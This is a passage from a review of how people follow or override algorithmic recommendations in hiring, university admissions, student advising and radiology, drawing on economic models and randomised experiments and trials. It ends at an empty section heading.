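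Under the best limits on a manager's discretion, the last applicant hired is equally good at every test score. If the last person hired among those who scored 60 is better than the last among those who scored 80, the firm should hire more applicants who scored 60 and fewer who scored 80. When quality, signals and biases all follow normal distributions, the best acceptance rate rises with the test score in an S-shaped curve. The curve is steeper for a manager who is more biased or less well informed, so her hiring depends more on the test.

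The firm can get the same result by setting only a minimum average score for the people a manager hires. With a minimum of 70, she can take an applicant who scored 55 if she also takes one who scored 85. A filter that rejects everyone below 70 would prevent the firm from using whatever she knew about the first applicant. If the firm does not know how biased or well informed she is, a minimum average can still be the best policy under some conditions. Managers who are well informed or strongly biased then hire people whose average score is exactly the minimum, while those with little information and little bias choose to stay above it.

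A manager who makes many exceptions may therefore have very good judgement or be very biased, and the firm cannot tell which from the exceptions alone. If two applicants have the same test score and the manager likes them equally, one because he is good and the other because she is biased towards him, no contract in the model can separate them. Her bias may be an honest mistake, since interviews may tell her mainly about social skills and she may overestimate how much these matter to the job. To tell good judgement from bias, firms need data on how their hires performed. *Discretion in Hiring* infers from such data that managers often overrule job tests because of bias or error.

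Frankel assumes the manager can form a private impression of every applicant without spending time or money. He notes that if interviews did take time or money, the firm might use the test to decide whom to interview. This is the usual reason for a filter, so his case for a minimum average is strongest for a short list that the manager would read in full anyway. With thousands of applications, the time a filter saves her could outweigh the loss of the good applicants it rejects.

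### Recommendations that are costly to refuse

In the models described so far, software affects decisions by supplying information or by changing who decides. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show that a recommendation can also act as a default that people are reluctant to depart from. It then changes their choices without changing their beliefs.

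They consider a choice between a safe and a risky action. In hiring, rejecting an applicant is safe and hiring one is risky. Suppose that rejecting a good applicant costs the firm 1 and hiring a bad one costs it 3. A manager who shares the firm's aims hires whenever the probability that the applicant is bad is at most

1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%

Now suppose that she suffers an additional loss of 6 if she hires someone against the software's advice and the person turns out badly. For applicants whom the software recommends rejecting, her limit becomes

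1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 6) = 10%

If hiring software advises against an applicant, a manager might weigh that advice with everything else she knows and estimate a 20 per cent chance that he would be a bad hire. She would hire him if she thought only of the firm, but fear of blame makes her reject him without changing her estimate.

The additional loss can come from the institution, for instance if mistakes made against the software's advice lead to an audit. Managers can build it into a job, as naviHealth did in a way by setting a target for how close stays should be to their predicted length. The loss can also come from psychology, since people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain and may judge losses relative to the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a study by Albright which found that recommendations changed how bail judges weighed risks.

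They prove that a larger penalty never makes people follow the recommendation less and never improves results for the organisation. The penalty applies only to mistakes, so it has no effect on someone who is sure of the right answer. It matters in doubtful cases, where an organisation would most want the person's judgement.

Without a penalty, a recommendation that people interpret correctly cannot make decisions worse on average. A penalty can make the recommendation worse than none, but does not always do so. In the paper's main example, the manager and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the applicant is bad if the two add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends rejection when its number is above one half. With the costs used here, the average loss per applicant is 0.375 if the manager decides alone and 0.188 if she also sees the recommendation. With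 the penalty of 6, she turns away too many good applicants and the loss rises to 0.199, but the firm keeps most of the benefit of the recommendation.

The firm can recover some of the loss by changing the algorithm's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess show that when people are afraid to override a particular recommendation, the algorithm should, under certain conditions, give it less often. They also suggest that the algorithm give no recommendation when it is unsure, which withholds some information from the manager but leaves her free to use her own.

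### Overrides as a limited budget

The model of scarce overrides by Pokharel and colleagues gives an exact rule for when to use one. With k overrides left for the next τ cases, including the current one, the agent overrides if the gain is at least

threshold = V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

V is the best total result she can expect from the remaining cases, given the overrides she has left. The threshold is therefore what she would lose later by having one fewer override. It is lower when she has more overrides left.

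In the earlier example with two cases and one override, the threshold was 5 points. This was the expected gain from the last case, where an override had an even chance of helping and gained 10 points on average when it did. How often she overrides the first recommendation depends on how the gains vary around that average. If every helpful override gains exactly 10 points, she overrides whenever it helps, which is half the time. If the gain is 4 or 16 points with equal probability, she overrides only when it is 16, which is a quarter of the time. If the gain is 2 points nine times out of ten and 82 points the tenth time, the average is still 10, but she overrides only 5 per cent of the time.

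Multiplying all the gains by ten would change none of these rates, because the threshold would rise tenfold too. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions and for any number of cases and overrides. Two departments could therefore have the same override rate even if overrides did ten times as much good in one of them. Pokharel and colleagues also simulate agents with 20 cases and five overrides. The agents save most of their overrides for the final cases when they face rare but very large gains, and spread them almost evenly when gains are more alike.

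The homelessness records from St Louis cover 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers used professional judgement, without seeing any scores, to place households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. The researchers fitted a simple decision tree to 34 facts about each household, treated its predictions as the standing policy, and counted every placement that differed from them as an override.

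They compared these overrides with the number of people who had left each type of housing in the previous week. When 4.4 more people than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would override a prediction of transitional housing and send the household to a shelter were 19 per cent lower. The odds of the opposite override were 10 per cent higher, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The odds of an override of either kind were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

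Caseworkers who were saving a limited number of overrides could produce this pattern, but so could caseworkers who were not. The researchers say that the results on free places fit any account in which scarcity affects discretion, and that the Monday peak may come from households that waited over the weekend. The records do not show how much good an override would have done or whether caseworkers had a fixed number of overrides. A decision tree can also leave out a factor that every caseworker considered, in which case some of the "overrides" were routine placements.

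### What would count against each model

The delegation condition is algebra, so no observation can refute it. But researchers can test whether organisations follow it by checking records to see whether they reduce discretion when a predictive model incorporates what their staff know. The other economic models also make testable predictions.

| Model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
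| Delegation condition, as an account of what organisations do | Staff keep just as much authority after software has absorbed most of their private information, although the metric covers the whole goal |
| Holmström and Milgrom | Stronger rewards for the measured task take nothing away from the unmeasured ones when someone checks them independently |
| Aghion and Tirole | People check proposals just as carefully when they have more cases and less time |
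| Athey and colleagues | Staff gather as much information when a reliable system has the final say as when they do |
| Frankel | Replacing a strict cut-off with an equivalent minimum average makes hires worse, even with a well-informed and fairly unbiased manager |
| McLaughlin and Spiess | Removing the blame for mistaken overrides, with the information unchanged, leaves decisions as they were |
| Pokharel and colleagues | People with few overrides left spend them on gains as small as people with many do, or let them expire when they would have helped |

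Several of these models predict a high acceptance rate, so observing one does not show which model is correct. If recruiters accept 95 per cent of recommendations, their employer could test the models by giving one group more time for each application, promising a second group that nobody will be blamed for a mistaken override, and doubling the number of exceptions a third group may make. More overrides in the first group would suggest that recruiters had lacked time to gather information. More in the second would suggest that they had feared blame, particularly if their written estimates of each applicant had not changed. More in the third would suggest that the limit on exceptions had constrained them.

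If none of these changes made a difference, the software might already have nearly all the information the recruiters have, or the recruiters might trust it more than its accuracy justifies. The models of recommendations and overrides leave out the second possibility because they assume that people correctly judge how useful the advice is.

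## Laboratory experiments on following and overriding recommendations

Experimenters usually know the correct answer to each case, so they can tell whether a person was right to override a recommendation. They can also randomly assign people to receive good advice, bad advice or none.

Researchers have long disagreed about how people respond to algorithmic advice. Work on automation bias suggests that people accept it with too little scrutiny. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still does better than the human alternative. There is also evidence of "algorithm appreciation". As Lee and colleagues note, laypeople sometimes give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Experiments with recruiters and physicians have found both too much deference and too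 little.

### Recruiters with better and worse software

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform. Each read 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew which applicants were good enough. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without software or with software that was right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or practically all of the time, and he told them how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they decided on 32 that counted towards a bonus of up to $20. The results leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

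| Software | Correct if recruiters had accepted every recommendation | Correct in fact | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Nearly perfect | Over 99% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua expected people to make better decisions with the weaker software, because they check a recommendation only when checking seems worth the effort. Suppose a recruiter who studies an application properly always makes the right decision, but counts the effort as a loss equal to a fifth of what that decision is worth to her. Studying is worth the effort if the software is wrong 25 per cent of the time, but not if it is wrong 15 per cent of the time. With the more accurate software, she does better to accept every recommendation, including the wrong ones.

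The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Compared with no software, the weaker version raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points and the stronger version by 2.1, with standard errors (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of 1.5 and 1.4. If the two versions were equally helpful, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that took account of recruiters' confidence. Recruiters with the weaker software scored 0.2 points higher on that scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the other factors in the analysis).

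The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker software spent ten seconds longer on each application than those with no software (standard error 2.8), while recruiters with the stronger software spent about as long as those with none. The weaker software seems to have made recruiters more attentive, and there is little sign that the stronger software made them less attentive.

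The experiment was designed to detect inattention, but it also found many unjustified overrides. Recruiters with the stronger software lost accuracy by overriding it rather than by following it too much. They were right about 74 per cent of the time, but would have been right about 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Their harmful overrides must therefore have outnumbered their helpful ones by about 11 in every 100 applications. Recruiters with nearly perfect software still overrode it about 15 per cent of the time, although they had been told it was more than 99 per cent accurate.

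### Biased recommendations about equal candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that participants followed recommendations much more closely. The 528 participants were US residents from an online research platform and were not selected for hiring experience. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them white men and two of them Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers had asked other people to rate the work histories beforehand, so that the four qualified candidates were about equally good.

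Participants chose from the first set of résumés without help. For three more sets, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. Random assignment determined whether the bias followed or reversed common American stereotypes about race and status.

Without recommendations, participants filling high-status jobs chose mostly white candidates 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent when the software recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the others. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.01). Algorithmic sensitivity was therefore about 0.81, although the outcome here is which group made up the majority of three choices, not whether one applicant succeeded. When the software was moderately biased, participants' choices almost matched its recommendations. They favoured white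 candidates 75 per cent of the time when the software did so 74 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent when it did so 26 per cent of the time.

The design made it easy to follow the advice. Participants had to drop one of four equally good candidates, so they could use the recommendation to break the tie without choosing a weaker candidate, and each choice decided which group had the majority. The experiment shows that human reviewers can follow biased advice when candidates are close, but it cannot show that they would pass over someone clearly better. Wilson and colleagues analysed only 1,526 of 2,300 decisions. They excluded 345 in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, and 429 because of an error in the recommendations that some early participants saw.

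In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson concluded, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The results for one-sided recommendations suggest that participants only partly resisted obvious bias, but each participant saw just one such set and had little chance to notice a pattern. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, one-sided advice against white candidates for high-status jobs cut the share choosing mostly white candidates by about 45 percentage points.

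### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Radiologists are far more expert than the participants in the résumé experiment, and they often have information about a patient that the software lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of medical conditions from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw either the image alone or the image with an AI prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. In one version of the experiment, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), 159 radiologists each read 60 different cases, 15 with each of these four combinations of information. Agarwal and colleagues compared the estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the medical conditions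 have no definitive test.

The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw these predictions, they moved their own estimates towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It improved when the AI's prediction was confident and worsened when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve the radiologists' average accuracy.

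Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view (automation neglect), and they treat it as independent evidence when it comes from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also predicts 80 per cent because of the same shadow. If its prediction adds nothing new, she should stay at 80 per cent. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will multiply the two odds and get 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If she also gives it only half the weight it would deserve as independent evidence, she will multiply by the square root of 4 instead and get 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. Her estimate is still too high, even though she has underweighted the AI's prediction.

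Agarwal and colleagues show that double counting can make the AI harmful, but automation neglect alone could not, since even underweighted information helps. For most patients, they find it best to leave the diagnosis to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. The clinical history gave radiologists valuable information that the AI lacked, which full automation would lose.

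None of these experiments involved teachers, but a teacher who grades an essay with a suggested mark faces a similar problem, because she and the software judge the same text. If its vocabulary impresses her and the software rewards vocabulary too, she may take the software's high mark as confirmation when it is only the same impression again. The radiologists' results cannot tell us whether teachers do this. (Admissions officers, in the field experiment by Lee and colleagues, barely reacted to which score they saw.)

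### Physicians and language models

A physician who asks a language model for an opinion can get a fluent argument for a diagnosis as well as a probability. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to be offered either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious mistakes deliberately inserted.

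About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the model, and those in the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. Patel, in a newsletter on healthcare, puts the gap at 14 percentage points. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial measures the effect of flawed advice compared with good advice, but does not show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. Training and the freedom to ignore the model evidently did not cancel the effect of its errors.

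An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, points to the opposite conclusion. Half of the physicians could use a language model along with their usual resources, and the rest had only those resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

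These physicians evidently missed most of what the model could offer. They had to decide what to ask it and may never have seen the diagnosis it produced when the researchers gave it the whole case, so they didn't necessarily reject good advice.

### Why some experiments find deference and others neglect

Part of the disagreement comes from the cases that researchers choose. Imagine a reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of recommendations regardless of their quality. If the software is right in 80 cases out of 100, she will accept 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and reject 16 of the 80 right ones. A researcher who plants errors and counts how many she accepts will report over-reliance, while one who uses nearly perfect software will report that she neglects good recommendations, even though she behaves the same way in both experiments.

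She cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones. If every case has only two possible answers, she is right in 68 cases out of 100, while the software alone would be right in 80. She would do even worse if she still made 20 overrides but fewer of them were in cases where the software was wrong. Lee and colleagues cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

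#### Expertise

Experience seems to make people less willing to follow advice, whether it is good or bad. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced rated 20 per cent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the very experienced 46 per cent, so even the most experienced misjudged more than half of the cases they would usually have got right.

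The same independence can be a disadvantage when the advice is good. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, nearly perfect software raised the accuracy of the more experienced recruiters by 10.9 percentage points and that of the less experienced by 16.8. The standard errors were 2.3 and 3.0, so chance could account for the difference between the two gains. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The specialists may have resisted the advice or had less to learn from it.

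#### Stakes and time

In the two hiring experiments, Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus for accuracy and often departed from the software, while Wilson's participants received $8.65 each and mostly followed it. The bonus may have made the recruiters think harder, but they were also professionals, knew how accurate their software was, and judged applicants who differed in ability, so the effect of money cannot be isolated by comparing the experiments. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people alert, but he did not vary the incentives to test this.

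Time pressure is an equally uncertain explanation. Wilson and colleagues set their four-minute limit partly because haste might lead people to rely on mental shortcuts, but everyone had the same limit, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had an hour for 44 applications, or more than 80 seconds each, but those without software spent about 20 seconds on each of the applications that counted, so their haste was mostly their own choice. The difficulty of checking a recommendation may explain more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently. A recruiter can check a licence number in seconds, but she has no similarly quick way to check a prediction that an applicant will leave within a year.

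#### The order of advice and judgement

People who form a view before they see a recommendation may be more likely to stick to their own view. If so, experiments that ask for a first view may understate how much people defer to recommendations in ordinary work. This would affect all seven clinical studies that *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reanalyses.

But the evidence that order matters is mixed. In one version of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists assess cases before seeing the AI's predictions, and found that the order had no effect on diagnostic quality. An employer that delays advice to protect its recruiters' judgement therefore cannot assume that the delay alone will improve their decisions.

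Whether people follow software may also depend on the order of its successes and failures. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists ten correct suggestions before any misleading ones, so the radiologists had good reason to trust the system. Research on algorithm aversion concerns people who have already seen an algorithm fail. Someone might show automation bias at first and algorithm aversion after a bad mistake. The two can also coexist. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings.

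### What a laboratory leaves out

Participants in experiments usually decide alone. At work, a recruiter can ask a colleague about an unusual career, and a radiologist can call the doctor who ordered the scan, which might reveal that a recommendation is wrong. Colleagues can also discourage overrides, for example if nobody else in the department makes them. Experiments also differ from practice in how people get information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models for diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, while a doctor in a consultation forms an opinion while still asking questions.

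Participants also don't have to meet targets like the one naviHealth set for keeping close to predicted lengths of stay. These experiments can therefore underestimate how far people comply with advice they believe is wrong.

Liability could make physicians more or less likely to follow a recommendation. A physician whose patient is harmed may have to defend in court a decision to override correct advice, or a decision to follow advice that any competent colleague would have questioned. In an experiment with fictitious patients, the physician risks at most a lower score. The most important predictions of the model of recommendations as costly defaults concern this kind of blame, so experiments that omit it cannot test them.

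The biggest omission in these experiments may be repeated use, since an hour with 44 applications is long enough to form a first impression of a system but not to develop habits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the cases that the software flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned which of its findings to trust, or stopped looking so carefully.

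## Randomised trials inside working institutions

Trials inside working institutions involve real applicants, students and patients, but researchers can test only what an institution is willing to try. Four large trials in university admissions, student advising, hiring and breast cancer screening used software in quite different ways, but people kept the final decision in all of them.

### A score that barely moved admissions officers

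Lee and colleagues worked with a selective US university that had rising applications and had made standardised test scores optional during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its old scoring tool relied heavily on those tests, so the admissions office wanted a new score to help officers decide where to focus. The researchers trained two models on the office's past decisions to predict whether it would admit an applicant. They trained Model 1 on one year of applications and Model 2 on two. Both models used grades, courses, essays, activities and personal background, but not recommendation letters. Officers received each prediction as a score from 1 to 10.

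The models were about equally accurate. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from that year's early round, Model 1 would rank the admitted one higher 81 per cent of the time and Model 2 82 per cent. Yet they gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment, and where they disagreed the average gap was about two points. The officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

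The 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed show how much the score mattered. The confidence intervals below follow from the paper's standard errors.

| Applicants | Number | Effect of showing the higher score on the chance of admission | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | +0.29 percentage points | −0.65 to +1.23 |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | +0.56 percentage points | −0.34 to +1.46 |
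| All disagreements | 14,305 | +0.42 percentage points | −0.23 to +1.07 |

Officers admitted 4.4 per cent of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one, so algorithmic sensitivity was about 0.004. Chance could easily produce a difference this small (p = 0.21). If a higher score never counted against anyone, the choice of score changed at most about one decision in a hundred. An increase of one percentage point would still be large for an applicant with a 4 per cent chance of admission, raising that chance by a quarter, and the data cannot rule it out.

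Larger gaps between the models' scores did not have larger effects on admission, though they should have if officers had relied on the score. Officers admitted more of the applicants shown with the higher score when the gap was two or three points, but fewer when it was one or five. Taken individually, some of these differences are too large to attribute to chance, but they point in opposite directions. (These directions follow from the admission rates in the paper, which prints the opposite sign for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher.) The average effect was only about half a percentage point among the 3,561 applicants to whom the models gave different scores, at least one of them a 9 or 10, and who had a better chance of admission.

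Officers admitted more applicants at each higher level of the displayed score. Since changing the score made so little difference, officers must mostly have agreed with it rather than followed it. The models had learned from the same office's earlier decisions, and officers could see the same strengths in the file for themselves.

The university did not use the score to automatically advance, reject or reassign any applicant, so it could affect a decision only by influencing an officer. The office presented it as a rough guide to which files to read early or look at again, not as a recommendation. Officers had letters that the models lacked, and they were trying to assemble a varied class, which no single applicant's score could do for them. They were experienced, and their office expected them to use their own judgement. Lee and colleagues suggest that these features made officers discount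 the score, but they did not vary any of them, so they cannot say which mattered.

The experiment also does not show what officers would have decided without a score, because every officer saw one for every applicant. Two models trained on overlapping records could have influenced officers in the same way for many applicants, and comparing the models would not reveal that influence. But the officers clearly did not follow the software as closely as participants did in Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment.

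### Advisers who knew things the records did not contain

Advisers at Georgia State University had software that flagged students at risk of failing or dropping out, but they had to decide how to respond. The university took part in a trial at eleven institutions. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* describes the trial as a test of "intensive, proactive, technology-enhanced advisement". At Georgia State, the trial randomly assigned 520 first-year students to a small team of specially trained advisers and 517 to the ordinary service. The special team used the alerts, regularly reviewed each student's degree plan and stepped in early when something looked wrong.

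After four years, the special team's students had grade averages 0.16 points higher and had earned six more credits. More of them had graduated after six years. But the trial tested the whole package, and its advisers had about 150 students each, half the usual number at the university, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the alerts. None of the other ten institutions achieved the same results, and many could not keep enough advisers to maintain the low caseloads.

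Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, used the special team's records to look for signs that advisers had private information about students. Suppose two students had nearly identical records when they enrolled, and an adviser told only one of them to book an appointment. If the advice reflected nothing beyond those records and had no effect, it would predict later results just as well if it were reassigned to the other student. The researchers made many random swaps of this kind in the data and checked whether the real advice was more strongly linked to grades or re-enrolment than the swapped advice.

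It did for five of 20 types of intervention, such as correcting a student's timetable or helping to plan a degree. These five accounted for 5,615 of 8,385 interventions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of all interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted", meaning that advisers used information an algorithm lacked to choose help that would work for that student.

They stress that the test can't prove this, and show mathematically that no test on such records could. A link would also appear if an intervention helped everyone equally. Students who ask for next term's timetable probably already intend to come back, so advice about it will predict that they do. The two-thirds figure also counts every intervention of the five types, although recommending a timetable was routine for most students. Because the comparison used records from enrolment, it counted a poor first-term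 mark as information the algorithm lacked, though the alert software might well have had it.

The advisers' notes are better evidence. One adviser arranged classes close together for a student whose health made walking difficult. Another let a student struggling with mathematics put the course off until the summer. A different student also wanted a break from mathematics but needed the credits to stay on track, so the adviser pressed them to take the course. A rule based only on the request would have treated these two students alike. Three of the five interventions were associated with worse grades. The notes suggest this was because advisers were seeking out students in trouble, for instance by phoning those who had missed appointments.

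Nobody had kept the alerts for these students, so the researchers could not tell when advisers followed the software, ignored it or had already noticed the problem. Without that information, no one can calculate an override rate. The notes do show that advisers learned a great deal by talking to students. Georgia State once had 700 students for every adviser, which would have left much less time for such conversations.

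### Interviews by software, job offers by people

The software studied in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) gathered information but made no recommendations. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company, hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European businesses. It randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants were offered a choice, and 78 per cent of those who made one chose the AI. The AI and the recruiters used the same interview guide and could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

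A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and the test results, then decided whether to offer the job. Recruiters evaluated the interviews they had conducted, and the company assigned them the AI's interviews in rotation.

Interviewers also use judgement when they decide what to pursue and when to stop. Jabarian and Henkel used a language model to classify the transcripts. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace, compared with 7 per cent for the AI. The AI also covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for recruiters. Automation thus removed many small decisions to give up on an applicant, although recruiters kept the decision that the company formally recognised.

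| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). Of the company's recruiters who answered a survey, 48 per cent had predicted that fewer of the AI's interviewees would stay, and only 13 per cent had predicted that more would. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

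Recruiters gave the AI's interviews slightly higher marks than their own, an average of 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale, but relied on those marks less. A mark one standard deviation higher went with a rise in the chance of an offer of 10.0 percentage points when a recruiter had conducted the interview and 7.1 points when the AI had. The language test became more important under AI interviewing, with the equivalent rise increasing from 11.5 to 13.7 points, though the evidence for this change is weaker (p < 0.10). These figures come from applicants who attended in person, because recruiters did not have to record marks for remote interviews.

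Recruiters still decided every case but relied more on a standardised metric once they no longer met the applicants. The shift away from the interview was strongest among recruiters who said they valued interviews more than tests. They may have distrusted the AI, or they may have missed impressions that a recording does not convey. The trial cannot separate these explanations because no recruiter evaluated an interview that a colleague had conducted, which might also have counted for less.

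Recruiters evidently kept applying their own standards. Among the 61 who had at least 25 applicants of each kind to review, those who made many offers after their own interviews also made many after the AI's (the correlation was 0.87), though some of this reflects differences between sites and jobs. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. This suggests that they examined the material, although they could be expected to need more time because they had not been present.

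All of this comes from entry-level call-centre jobs with a continuous supply of applicants and vacancies. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, cautions that results from one provider, labour market and type of job may not apply to others. PSG's recruiters only had to decide whether each applicant was good enough, whereas a recruiter filling a single senior post has to compare candidates.

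### How many radiologists read a mammogram

In the Swedish MASAI trial, software controlled how much human judgement each patient received. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden, so that one may catch what the other misses. According to Lund University, the trial's software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists.

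Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

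The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent worse than the usual method, and they succeeded because the upper limit is below 1.20. They did not show that it was better on this measure. ecancer reported that it reduced later diagnoses by 12 per cent, but an increase of up to 18 per cent would also fit the data.

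The evidence of improvement is stronger for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, which was 80.5 per cent with the software and 73.8 per cent without it (p = 0.031). Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not bring more false alarms.

ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results in which radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. If that figure counts readings, about 88 in every 100 women had one reader and 12 had two, since 100 women would normally need 200 readings and a 44 per cent cut leaves 112.

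Every mammogram still went to a radiologist, so the routing share as defined earlier was 100 per cent. That figure does not reflect that most women lost a second human opinion, or that the remaining radiologist gained authority because no colleague was reading the same image. Whoever set the risk score at which a second radiologist read the image had rule-level discretion over both changes.

The trial cannot separate the effects of the triage and the marks, because the women in the AI group had both. Fewer readings might have done harm without the marks, or the marks might have done more good with two readers. Cancer rates measure what the radiologists and the software achieved together, which matters most to patients, but they do not show whether a radiologist reached her own view of an image or only checked the marked areas.

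### What each institution automated

| Trial | What the software did | What people still decided | Effect on their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Scored applicants | Every admission | Little sign that it mattered which score they saw |
| Schechtman and colleagues | Flagged students at risk | Whom to help and how | Unknown, though advisers used much that was not in the records |
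| Jabarian and Henkel | Conducted interviews | Every job offer | Less weight on the interview, and probably more on the language test |
| Gommers and colleagues | Chose the number of readers and marked images | What each mammogram showed | No second opinion for most women |

The score in the admissions trial had the least visible effect, although scores are what people usually worry about. Automation had larger effects on how information was gathered and how cases were routed, and an override rate would have missed both. PSG's recruiters had no recommendation to override. In Sweden, one could count how often radiologists dismissed the software's marks, but that count would leave out the readings that never took place.

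The comparison is rough, since the trials measured different things in different occupations. Admissions officers might also rely more on grades if software summarised the essays for them, and recruiters might ignore a score if they had one. No trial automated the decision itself, so the trials cannot test the claim that discretion disappears when software rejects an applicant or refuses a treatment without human review.

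### Which institutions agree to a trial

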